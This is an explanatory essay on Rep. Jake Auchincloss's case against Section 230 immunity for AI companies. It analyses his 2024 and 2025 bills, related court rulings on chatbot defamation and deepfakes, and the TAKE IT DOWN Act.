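# Jake Auchincloss's argument that AI companies should not receive Section 230 immunity

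## Section 230 and the unsettled question of who answers for AI output

Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic US representative from Massachusetts, argues that Congress should not give AI companies the legal immunity that Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, gave social media companies. He has put this argument into two bills, the Intimate Privacy Protection Act of 2024 and the Deepfake Liability Act of 2025.

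Auchincloss's argument assumes that Congress can still choose whether to give AI companies immunity. That depends on how Section 230, a statute about message boards, applies to software that writes its own sentences. Lawyers disagree about this, and as of December 2026 no US appeals court appears to have decided the question.

### How the immunity works

Section 230 grew out of two lawsuits over online forums. Defamation law at the time distinguished a publisher, such as a newspaper, from a distributor, such as a bookshop. A publisher could be liable for carelessly printing a defamatory statement, but a distributor could be liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. In 1991 one court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what appeared on its forums (Rozenshtein 2024, *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*). In 1995 a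 New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it did moderate its boards. A company that moderated its forums therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did not. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 largely to undo the Prodigy ruling.

Section 230(c)(1) forbids treating an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." An interactive computer service is, roughly, any website, app or other online service that many people can use. The statute, *47 USCS § 230*, defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because of the word "another", the immunity covers only information that somebody else supplied.

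Suppose a newspaper's website carries an article falsely accusing a baker of poisoning customers. The baker can sue the newspaper because it created the article. If a reader types the same accusation in the comments, the reader is the information content provider, and the baker can sue the reader but generally not the newspaper. Liability depends on who wrote the accusation, even though both versions appear on the same company's web page. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) likewise states that online services remain responsible for information they developed themselves. Cox, in a retrospective for the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2022), wrote that the law's fundamental principle is that people who create illegal content should be liable for it.

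Cases are harder when a service does something to other people's information. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this test with a suit against Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the immunity covered an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, even if some descriptions were discriminatory, but not search and email systems that the company had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. The court suggested that a site may offer "neutral tools" if they do not themselves contribute to the illegality.

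If a company loses Section 230 immunity, the plaintiff still has to prove defamation, negligence or whatever else the complaint alleges. This requirement has mattered a good deal in the AI cases.

### Whose words a chatbot produces

A chatbot is hard to classify under this scheme. The user supplies a prompt, the developer supplies a model trained on text that millions of other people wrote, and the result may be a sentence nobody has written before.

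Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, pointed out that the law does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and wrote that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content." Cox told The Washington Post the same year that when someone challenges ChatGPT's output as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned the same way during an oral argument in 2023, suggesting that AI-generated polemics would be content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content," according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

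A justice's question from the bench does not bind a court, and Rozenshtein cautions against treating the sponsors' views as conclusive evidence of what Congress intended in 1996. But Cox's reading can rest on the text alone. The definition covers anyone responsible "in part", so a user's contribution to an answer does not by itself remove the company's responsibility. The case is clearest when a model "hallucinates", producing a false claim that appears nowhere in its training data, because the company cannot then attribute the claim to another author.

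The opposing reading, that Section 230 protects AI output, relies on the fact that a chatbot generates text only when a user prompts it. The 2023 Congressional Research Service paper describes one commentator's argument that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input" because it applies predictive algorithms to a user's request and publicly available information. On that description, it resembles a search engine, and appeals courts have held that Section 230 protects search engines from suits over their results. Two federal trial courts also protected the search terms that an engine suggests automatically, reasoning that a suggestion only shows which words other websites and users have connected with the plaintiff's name. A language model similarly predicts likely words from patterns in other people's writing. The same process produces lawful text for one user and defamatory text for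 another, which is close to what courts have meant by a neutral tool.

The analogy with suggested search terms is the weakest part of this argument. A suggested phrase leads the reader to pages that other people wrote and can be held responsible for, while a chatbot's paragraph can contain the whole accusation. Law professor Eugene Volokh, whose 2023 paper on AI and libel Brown cites, pointed out that immunity for an AI company's libelous output would leave the victim with nobody to sue. In the newspaper example, the baker could at least sue the reader.

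The neutral-tool reading is stronger where a product mostly repeats what it finds. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that the immunity often still applies when AI pulls quotations and snippets from sources as a search engine does, while a chatbot's personalized answers look "far more like authored speech." A product can do both in one reply. The user's conduct may matter too. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, regards chatbot developers as at least partial creators of the output, and so outside Section 230, but finds it hard to justify liability where a user deliberately got around a company's reasonable safeguards. Miers told Brown that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

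### Ranking and recommending

The neutral-tool reading draws heavily on cases about algorithmic amplification, the automated ranking or recommendation of content to people who did not ask for it. Several federal appeals courts have treated amplification as an ordinary part of publishing other people's material. The Second Circuit, for instance, held that Facebook does not create or develop a post when its algorithms match it to users by objective factors that apply to any content.

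The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of a woman killed by ISIS attackers sued Google over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. Rozenshtein records that at oral argument Justice Thomas said he was "confused", Justice Jackson "thoroughly confused" and Justice Alito "completely confused". The Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230. Wyden and Cox, who wrote the law, stress that the plaintiffs lost because their underlying claim that the platform had aided terrorism failed, not because Section 230 protected Google.

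In August 2024, the Third Circuit broke with the other appeals courts by ruling in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's algorithmic recommendations. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died attempting the "blackout challenge", a dare to choke oneself, after TikTok's recommendation feed showed her a video of it. Her mother sued. The court reasoned that the feed an algorithm compiles is the company's own expression, so the claim did not concern information from "another" provider, which is what Section 230 covers. It drew on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous month that had described platforms' choices in curating posts as expression that the First Amendment protects. The ruling allowed the suit over the recommendations to continue but did not find TikTok liable.

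Defenders of the immunity criticized the decision. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, counts it among the rulings with which courts have "chipped away" at the law. The Ninth Circuit has kept to the older view. On April 28, 2026, it held that Section 230 barred claims that anti-Rohingya content on Facebook had incited violence in Myanmar, because third parties had supplied the content, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026). Judge Marsha Berzon wrote separately that she reached that result only because precedent required it. *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026) quotes her concurrence, in which she says that without that precedent she would have limited the term "publisher" to traditional decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, and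 would have excluded recommending it.

The Third Circuit's reasoning weakens AI companies' case for immunity. If arranging other people's videos counts as a company's own expression, composing a new paragraph surely does too. The Ninth Circuit's approach may not protect these companies either, since a court can protect ranking and still refuse to protect generated text.

### The rulings on AI output so far

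On March 24, 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, reached different conclusions about Section 230 in two suits against Meta over scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. Law professor Eric Goldman analyzes both rulings in the blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim because the scammers alone had made the content and Meta's tools were neutral. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative tool, Advantage+ Creative, had produced some of the false text and images, and Seeborg refused to dismiss on Section 230 grounds. For example, a scammer might ask for an advertisement promising enormous weekly returns, and the tool might add lines about escaping life from paycheck to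 paycheck. Seeborg reasoned that such language was "still the creation of Meta," even though the scammer had inspired it.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, object to this ruling on the ground that the generative tool is neutral. They argue that the tool depends on what the advertiser types and works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, so by the logic of *Suddeth* the immunity should have covered it too. They also call the decision unprecedented. Their objection has some force when the tool merely rewords a promise the advertiser has made, but less when it adds a false claim the advertiser did not make.

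*Bouck* is the closest the courts have come to an answer, but its reach is limited. Seeborg was taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, the product was an advertising tool rather than a chatbot, and no other court has to follow a trial judge. Seeborg dismissed the suit in June. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's immunity by alleging that it helped write the false statements, but that allegation made their suit in substance a securities fraud claim, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law.

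Rulings in suits over chatbots have so far rested on grounds other than Section 230 immunity. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. The law firm Quinn Emanuel attributes the result to ordinary principles of fault and damages, since ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and OpenAI had worked to reduce them. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed against Google over false accusations from its Bard chatbot. According to Claims Journal (2026), that early-stage decision also rested on ordinary defamation precedents. *Defamation by chatbot*, a February 2026 column in the Daily Journal, stated that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI output. Its author's firm represents Starbuck, but Nolan had reported much the same in October 2025.

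AI companies have not been consistent about Section 230. At a Senate hearing in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," according to Semafor. OpenAI nevertheless raised Section 230 in its defense against a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT. 1001rss covers the case in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Accounts conflict on whether the chatbot company Character.AI invoked Section 230 in a similar suit. A researcher who worked on the case told Nolan that it had not, but Semafor reports that its lawyers did and that the judge did not directly address the point.

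A suit that three Tennessee teenagers brought in March 2026 may force a court to decide whether Section 230 covers AI output. They allege that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of the immunity's limits. An appellate ruling could still take years, partly because the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that a company denied the immunity must wait for its case to end before appealing (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026).

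### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2023

Two senators tried to settle the question by statute before Auchincloss introduced either of his bills. On June 14, 2023, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies* (2023), Hawley said Congress could not make "the same mistakes with generative AI as we did with Big Tech". Blumenthal added that AI companies should have to take responsibility for business decisions while they are developing their products. Auchincloss's comparison with social media was therefore already in use and had support from both parties. The announcement's leading example of harm was the deepfake, a realistic fabricated image of a real person.

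The bill would have added a clause to Section 230 withdrawing the immunity from AI companies in any civil claim or criminal prosecution that involved the use or provision of generative AI. The announcement describes this in one place as clarifying the law and in another as stripping immunity away. On Cox's reading, only "clarify" is right, because AI companies did not have the immunity in the first place. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer in Oklahoma, shares Cox's view of the text. But he told Nolan that a sponsor might still want the clause because courts have tended to interpret Section 230 as broadly as they can, and some have excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Hawley's bill was meant to keep judges from doing the same for AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected, and the bill went no further.

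## The 2024 bill: immunity in exchange for a duty of care

Auchincloss was comparing AI with social media before his 2024 bill. In January 2023 he gave a short House floor speech, written by ChatGPT, supporting a proposed US–Israel center for AI research. In *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press report that his office republished, he said he wanted to spur debate about AI and avoid a repeat of social media, which had grown faster than Congress could react. He thought lawmakers should not be reflexively hostile to AI but should not wait too long to regulate it. His one specific suggestion was a "public counterweight" to the big technology firms that would give universities and smaller developers access to computing power, algorithms and data. None of the remarks in the report concerned Section 230 or liability.

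In a March 2024 interview with the Boston public broadcaster GBH, *Why Rep. Jake Auchincloss supports the bill that could ban TikTok* (2024), Auchincloss said that social media corporations should face regulation, as traditional media had for decades, and that the public could ask them not to carry defamation, intimate privacy violations and cyberstalking. He also distinguished freedom of speech from "freedom of reach", saying that people may post whatever political opinion they like but have no right to have an algorithm show it to 100 million others. "Algorithms do not have First Amendment rights," he said. The Supreme Court's *Moody* decision that July made this look too simple as a statement of law. The bill he introduced that month does not depend on this claim, because it deals with hosting and removing material and does not address ranking.

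### What a service would have to do

On July 30, 2024, Auchincloss and Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, introduced H.R. 9187, the *Intimate Privacy Protection Act* (2024). Under the bill, an interactive computer service would have Section 230 immunity only while it ran a "reasonable process" for addressing cyberstalking, intimate privacy violations and digital forgeries. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast recalled that the bill's name had earlier belonged to a different proposal, a criminal ban on sharing intimate images.

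The bill defines cyberstalking as a course of conduct directed at a specific person that causes, or would cause a reasonable person, substantial emotional distress or fear of bodily harm. An intimate privacy violation is an intimate image, real or fabricated, that someone has made, obtained or shared without the consent of a person shown in it. A digital forgery is audiovisual material that is "virtually indistinguishable" from an authentic record of what a person said, did or looked like, and is reasonably likely to cause harm. It need not be sexual, so a fabricated video of a candidate withdrawing from an election could qualify.

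The duty of care requires a service, at a minimum, to have processes to:

- prevent these harms "to the extent practicable";
- let people report them in a clear and accessible way;
- investigate each report;
- remove, within 24 hours, material that the service knows or has reason to know is one of them;
- preserve the data that victims need for legal proceedings, and use those data for nothing else;
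- remove or block content that a court has found unlawful;
- meet any further requirement that "the Commission" considers necessary.

The removal requirement applies even without a complaint, because a service's own scanning software might give it "reason to know" about an image. The bill is also vague about which agency could add requirements. In the Communications Act, which contains Section 230, "the Commission" ordinarily means the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but a later clause of the bill tells the Federal Trade Commission to write the implementing rules within 180 days, in consultation with the FCC. The bill would apply to anything available online from the day it became law, so services could have to satisfy the condition before either agency had explained it.

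Most of this list follows a proposal by Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Her *How to Fix Section 230* (2023) called for nearly the same duties, including reporting channels, data logging and compliance with court rulings. The last responds to a case in which California's highest court held that Section 230 excused the review site Yelp from obeying an order to remove a defamatory review. Citron had earlier proposed, with Lawfare founder Benjamin Wittes, that services take "reasonable steps" against unlawful uses. She later came to think this standard was too uncertain, because juries would have to invent it and nervous companies might remove too much, so she specified the steps. H.R. 9187 brings back some of that uncertainty because its list is only a minimum. A company that did everything on it could still face the argument that its process as a whole was not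 reasonable.

Citron illustrates the problem with Matthew Herrick's suit against the dating app Grindr. According to Herrick, an ex-boyfriend set up fake profiles with nude photographs of him and invitations to act out rape fantasies at his apartment. Some 1,400 men confronted him over ten months. He complained to Grindr repeatedly and got only an automatic reply. He argued that the app was defectively designed because it could not identify and block abusive users, but the courts held that Section 230 barred his claims, and Grindr never had to explain what it had done. Citron argues that under a duty of care, the two sides would have exchanged evidence about Grindr's practices, and a jury would have decided whether the company had earned its immunity.

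### What a service would lose

Citron's proposal and the bill differ most in what immunity a company loses if it fails to meet the condition. Under Citron's proposal, it would lose immunity only for claims about intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking or cyber harassment. H.R. 9187 has no such limit. Under the bill, the (c)(1) immunity "only applies" to a provider that is running the required process, and (c)(1) is the source of the immunity for every kind of claim about other people's posts. A company could argue that the new paragraph's heading, which names the three harms, limits the condition to suits about them, but the operative words give that argument little support.

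The earlier example of the baker whom a reader falsely accused in a newspaper's online comments shows how severe this could be. Suppose the newspaper's site has a button for reporting comments and an editor who reviews the reports on weekdays, but no procedure for removing a deepfake within 24 hours, because nobody has ever posted one there. Today the immunity would generally end the baker's suit against the newspaper. Under H.R. 9187, the baker could argue that the newspaper lacked the required process, and the newspaper would lose its immunity in a case that has nothing to do with deepfakes.

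The newspaper would not lose the case just because it had lost immunity. The bill creates no new right to sue and sets no fine, so the baker would still have to prove defamation, including whatever degree of fault state law requires of a company that carries someone else's words. If the court treated the newspaper as a distributor, the claim would probably fail unless, say, the baker had complained in writing and the newspaper had left the comment up. The penalty for lacking a deepfake procedure is therefore that ordinary law applies to everything users post on the site.

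Even a newspaper with a good procedure would face higher legal costs. Courts can now dismiss many of these suits at the outset, because the immunity applies even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. Whether a company's process is reasonable depends on facts, so the parties would have to gather evidence. Citron accepts that this would cost money and that companies might settle some weak claims to avoid it. In a footnote she suggests that judges might decide the question early, after limited fact-finding, though she is not sure this would work. In her version, these costs arise only in suits about online abuse. Under the bill as written, anyone suing over a user's post could dispute the adequacy of the deepfake process, so the baker's suit would partly concern how the newspaper handles intimate images. This looks like a drafting choice, since a few words tying the condition to claims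 about the three harms would have avoided it.

The bill would leave two protections in place. Section 230(c)(2) would still shield services that remove objectionable material in good faith, such as a newspaper that deletes a comment. Section 230 would also still protect users, such as someone who forwards another person's email, without requiring them to run any process, because the bill's condition applies only to providers of a service.

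The bill does not distinguish large services from small ones. Auchincloss said that "trillion dollar social media corporations" should have a duty of care, but the newspaper's comment section and a hobbyist's forum would have the same duty. Citron calls the worry about small companies "a fair point" but answers that small sites can do great damage. Her example is Anon-IB, a site for nonconsensual intimate images that probably has few employees and has, she writes, tormented thousands of women and girls. That is a good reason not to exempt every small site, but it does not explain why a forum with no history of abuse should need the same procedures as Facebook.

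### Solicitation and encouragement

The bill would also amend the definition of an information content provider, the party responsible for creating or developing content, by inserting "including through solicitation or encouragement" after "creation or development". A site that asked its users for stolen nude photographs would then be partly responsible for creating the ones they sent. Because the photographs would no longer come only from "another" provider, the site would have no immunity for them, however good its reporting and removal procedures were.

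Citron argues that courts have turned a law for "Good Samaritans", the statute's term for services that screen out offensive material, into protection for sites that seek it out. She cites The Dirty, a gossip site whose operator selected and posted users' "scoops" about people, including nude images. A federal appeals court held the site immune in 2014. She also cites the Candid Forum, whose front page told visitors that phone cameras had made "upskirt" photographs easier than ever to take. Such sites might move abroad to escape American lawsuits, but Citron expects slower loading and foreign regulators to make that less attractive.

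Her article proposed withdrawing immunity from sites that "purposefully or deliberately" invite, promote or retain stalking, harassment or intimate privacy violations, and have at least some reason to recognize the material as such. The bill's clause requires no such purpose and applies to all kinds of content. This matters because almost every site with a comment box encourages people to post. The bill does not settle how broadly courts should read the clause. A court could read it narrowly, so that a site must have encouraged whatever made the content unlawful. That would be close to the material contribution test that many courts already use. Under a broad reading, a site that invites people to review a restaurant might be treated as a co-author of a defamatory review.

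The bill also does not settle who is responsible for AI output. It never uses the terms "artificial intelligence" or "generative model." It treats a digital forgery the same whether a person made it with editing software or a model generated it, and it places the duty on the services where such material appears. If Cox is right that generative AI companies have no immunity for what their products create, the bill has no immunity to take away from them for that output. If the neutral-tool reading is right, they would have to run the required process to keep their immunity. The solicitation clause might cover an app that invites users to upload a classmate's photograph and undress it, but a court would have to interpret the clause that way. In 2024, then, Auchincloss was applying the lesson of social media mainly to social media companies, and AI was the reason the problem had become urgent.

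### The case for the bill and the figures behind it

His office's announcement, *Auchincloss Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tackle Rise in Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2024), argues that platforms have too little reason to keep users safe or deal with harmful content because Section 230 shields them from liability. It cites "nudification" apps, which students had used to make fake pornographic images of classmates. Auchincloss called the spread of such images "deeply disturbing" and warned of long-term psychological damage to women and teenage girls. EPIC's *Auchincloss calls for tech accountability in battle against 'deepfake porn'* (2024), a summary of a local news report, says that in August he explained that platforms would have to remove the content but save the data, so that victims could use the data in criminal or civil cases.

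Speaking as a parent, Hinson said that Big Tech companies should not be able to "hide behind Section 230" if they failed to protect users. Barton (2024), in *Iowa's Ashley Hinson introduces bill to combat AI 'deepfakes'*, reported that she also pointed to a clause under which the bill may not be construed to infringe First Amendment rights. That clause adds little, since the Constitution overrides a statute anyway.

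Six organizations endorsed the bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, of which Citron is vice president, work on privacy and online abuse. The others were the National Organization for Women and three groups that campaign against sexual or domestic violence: the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, the National Alliance to End Sexual Violence and the National Network to End Domestic Violence. Citron compared the bill with the basic duties of nearly every industry to prevent foreseeable harm. Omny Miranda Martone, who founded the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, supported it as a victim of deepfake pornography. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, said platforms should not be immune if they "knowingly enable such harms", which is a narrower principle than the bill's because a service can fail to run the required process without knowingly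 enabling harm.

The announcement opens by stating, without a source, that 98% of online deepfake imagery is pornography and that 99% of that targets women. Both figures match the 2023 *State of Deepfakes* report, which Euronews (2023) attributes to analysts for homesecurityheroes.com, a website about protection from identity fraud. The analysts studied 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites. The 98% is therefore a share of videos, and "imagery" is too broad a word for it. It excludes still images, which the nudification apps in the announcement typically produce. The 99% is a share of the people targeted, not of the videos.

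The figures also depend on where the analysts looked. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* checked the same figures in 2026, after Northern Irish politicians quoted them, and found that the report supported the claims. It says the analysts searched deepfake forums, dedicated deepfake websites and some of the most popular pornography sites. Such a search will find a great deal of pornography, and may miss a fake political clip or an image passed around a school. The report does give good evidence that deepfake pornography overwhelmingly targets women, and another company's 2019 count of 14,678 videos had a similar result.

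The report also placed 90% of deepfake pornography on dedicated deepfake sites and the remaining 10% on mainstream pornography sites. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) counted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos on MrDeepFakes alone in November 2023. The videos depicted 3,800 people and had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. These numbers fit the solicitation clause, which targets sites that solicit such material, better than they fit Auchincloss's emphasis on trillion-dollar social media companies. But they cannot show that social media has little of it, because of where the analysts searched. Auchincloss's office (2025) repeated both percentages in the same words when he introduced the Deepfake Liability Act in December 2025.

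Congress Docket's page on H.R. 9187, the *Intimate Privacy Protection Act* (2024), lists only two actions, the bill's introduction and its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, both on July 30, 2024. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

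## The 2025 bill: no immunity for AI-generated content

Auchincloss revived the duty of care in the next Congress and added a rule about AI. On December 1, 2025, he and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced H.R. 6334, the *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025). In an interview covered in KSL's *Maloy's bipartisan bill aims to curb nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, Maloy credited him with the idea and said he had approached her because Utah had been "really forward thinking" on the problem.

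### Journalists, social media and the boardroom

Auchincloss had already said that regulation of AI should start with social media. In July 2025, the Senate dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from its budget bill. Auchincloss told All Rise News, in *'They fold like a cheap suit'*, that Congress had to act, but that over-regulating a fast-moving technology would be a mistake. He was most worried by Mark Zuckerberg's talk of chatbots as friends for children.

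By December he was putting his argument more sharply. "AI shouldn't have special privileges & immunities that journalists don't get," he said in his office's announcement, *Auchincloss, Maloy introduce bipartisan bill carving out bots & deepfakes* (2025). The comparison holds for what journalists write themselves. The baker can sue a newspaper over its own false article, and it is hard to see why a chatbot's maker should have more protection when the chatbot writes the same accusation.

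The comparison with journalists works less well for content they host. A newspaper's website has the same immunity for readers' comments as Facebook has for users' posts, and The Argument's *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco*, which favors amending Section 230, warns that comment sections could not survive without it. The comparison therefore supports making AI companies legally responsible for their products' output, but not putting new conditions on the immunity for hosting, which newspapers share. Equal treatment would also leave AI companies with newspapers' defenses in defamation suits, including the fault requirements that helped OpenAI defeat Walters's claim.

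Auchincloss also argued that Congress should get ahead of the problem "instead of being left in the dust like we were with social media." But Congress passed Section 230 immunity in 1996, before Facebook or YouTube existed, and ran into difficulty later, when members wanted to change it. In a November 2025 interview excerpted in Question Everything's *Make A Quick Phone Call To Fix The Internet*, Auchincloss said his main aim was to "crack the door open on Section 230." He said technology lobbyists resist fiercely and routinely warn that any regulation will make America lose to China.

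Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a version of the timing argument that fits this history better. In March 2026 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that the first such law in a field often becomes the last major one, because it determines who has the power to resist later corrections. That is a good reason to settle the question of AI immunity before companies come to depend on the answer, and an equally good reason to draft the law carefully.

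Auchincloss's remaining argument is that liability would give companies an incentive to act. In *Lawmakers Unveil New Bills to Curb Big Tech's Power and Profit*, he told Alter (2025) that if a company knows it will be liable for deepfake pornography, cyberstalking or AI-created content, "that becomes a board level problem." Maloy likewise told KSL that platforms "don't have any reason to do enough" while they are immune.

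Damages in one deepfake suit would hardly worry the board of a trillion-dollar corporation. But H.R. 6334 keeps the 2024 bill's broad wording, under which a service that lacks the required process loses its (c)(1) immunity for every kind of claim, and a board would worry about that. This breadth looks like a drafting flaw when applied to a newspaper's comment section, but it may also be what makes the bill effective against Meta. It is hard to reconcile with Maloy's description of the bill as narrowly tailored.

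### The generative-model clause

The AI rule is a short insertion in Section 230's definition of an information content provider. After "creation or development", H.R. 6334 would add "including through solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model". Solicitation and encouragement come from the 2024 bill, but the reference to generative models is new.

Although the bill's title refers to deepfakes, the clause applies to information of any kind. It would cover a chatbot's false accusation, its dangerous advice about a drug dose, or the invented advertising copy at issue in *Bouck*. A good process for handling intimate images would not change this, because meeting the duty of care protects a company only for information that comes from somebody else, and the clause makes a company that uses a generative model a source of the information itself.

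The bill does not define "generative model". Nor does it identify whose "use" counts, and the answer matters a great deal. When a person asks a chatbot a question, the company runs the model on its servers to produce the answer, so one can say that the company uses the model. In everyday speech, though, the person typing is the one who "uses" ChatGPT. A court could read the clause in any of these ways:

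- **The company uses the model.** The output is then the company's own information, and Section 230 does not protect it.
- **Only the person prompting uses the model.** The company could argue that the output came from "another" information content provider. The clause might then strengthen its case, because Congress would have named the customer as a creator.
- **Both use it.** The company would have no immunity for the output, and the person prompting could be responsible as well.

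The last reading fits the statute best, since the definition's words "in whole or in part" allow several parties to be responsible for the same information. It also fits the sponsors' announcement, which says the amendment clarifies that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content. Deseret News reported more cautiously that such content would not "automatically" have the immunity. Under the customer-only reading, a plaintiff could still argue that the existing definition makes the company partly responsible, but that would leave the present dispute unresolved. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2023 avoided much of this difficulty by covering the "use or provision" of generative AI.

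Other businesses could also be users. Suppose the newspaper puts an AI-written summary above its comments, and the summary repeats a reader's accusation against the baker. Today the newspaper could argue that it only condensed what someone else wrote. Under H.R. 6334, the immunity would probably not cover the newspaper, because it used a generative model to create the summary. The company that built the model might be harder to hold liable if it only released the model for others to download, since it neither ran the software nor wrote the prompt.

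### Three cases

**A chatbot defames someone.** A customer asks a chatbot about the bakery, and it answers that the baker was convicted of poisoning people. The claim appears nowhere else. Under current law, the company could invoke Section 230 and argue that its product is a neutral tool. That defense fails under Cox's reading of the statute.

Under the bill, the defense should fail if the company counts as a user of the model. If only the customer counted as a user, the customer would be the sole creator of an accusation they did not know or suggest, which is a strong reason for a court to reject that reading. The baker would still have to prove defamation. A public figure would also have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is hard to apply to software. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert,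 2026) discusses an unusual theory in Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, in which the chatbot allegedly "ratted out" its own maker. H.R. 6334 would not make actual malice easier to prove.

If a student uses one company's app to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate and posts it on another company's social network, the student is responsible for the post under current law and would remain so under the bill. The network is generally immune from the classmate's suit today, even if it ignored her complaints, although a separate federal law now requires it to remove the image when she asks.

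The generative-model clause would not affect the network, because the network did not use a model to make anything. It would keep its immunity as long as it followed the required process. The bill therefore would not remove Section 230 immunity for all AI-generated content, since a site that meets the duty of care would still be protected for AI content that a user uploads.

The app's maker can argue today that the student supplied both the photograph and the idea, and it could make the same argument under the bill if only the student "used" the model. If the company used it too, it would have no immunity for the image. The classmate would still need a claim against the company under some other law, such as one for negligent design. KSL reported that the bill would let private citizens sue companies, but its text, like the 2024 bill's, creates no new right to sue.

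**A platform's own image generator makes the deepfake.** The student uses a generator built into the social network, and the picture appears there directly, so one company has both made and published the image. The *Bouck* ruling suggests that current law may already deny immunity in this case, and the Tennessee teenagers' suit against xAI could test whether it does.

Under the company-use or shared-use reading, H.R. 6334 would deny the company immunity even if it had a fast and careful removal process, because the image would not be another party's information. Under the customer-only reading, the company could present itself as the host of the student's picture and rely on its removal process. The undefined word "use" therefore matters most in this case, the one closest to the bill's title, because the student did ask for the deepfake.

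### Changes to the duty of care and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Between Auchincloss's two bills, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, *Public Law 119–12* (2025). Deseret News reported that it passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person, including realistic fabrications, without consent, subject to conditions that differ for adults and minors. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

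The Act also gave platforms one year to set up a notice and removal procedure. Once a victim submits a valid request, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements as it does its rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Act does not amend Section 230. H.R. 6334 would make a revised version of this removal procedure part of the duty of care, so a company without one would risk losing its immunity as well as facing action by the Commission.

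| | 2024 bill (H.R. 9187) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | 2025 bill (H.R. 6334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| What triggers removal | The service knows or has reason to know of the material | A valid request from the victim | A valid request from the victim |
| Fabrications covered | Realistic and harmful, sexual or not | Intimate images only | Intimate images only |
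| Cyberstalking | Covered | Not covered | Covered, with a tighter definition |
| Consequence of failure | Loss of immunity | Federal Trade Commission enforcement | Both |

The 2025 bill's duty of care covers forgeries more narrowly, so it would not apply to a fabricated video of a candidate withdrawing from an election, which the 2024 version could have covered. But if an AI company's model made the video, the generative-model clause could still deny that company immunity for it.

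The 2025 bill defines cyberstalking more narrowly than the 2024 bill did. The course of conduct must be "deliberate", and it must distress or frighten the victim and also be of a kind that would distress or frighten a reasonable person. Under the 2024 bill, either effect was enough.

H.R. 6334 would also add conditions to removal requests for intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires victims to show only that the image depicts them and that someone published it without their consent. The bill would exclude images that relate to a matter of public concern or that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and it would require substantial distress or fear of bodily harm. Victims or their representatives would have to confirm their status under penalty of perjury. These conditions should reduce abusive requests, but they would also make genuine requests harder for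 victims.

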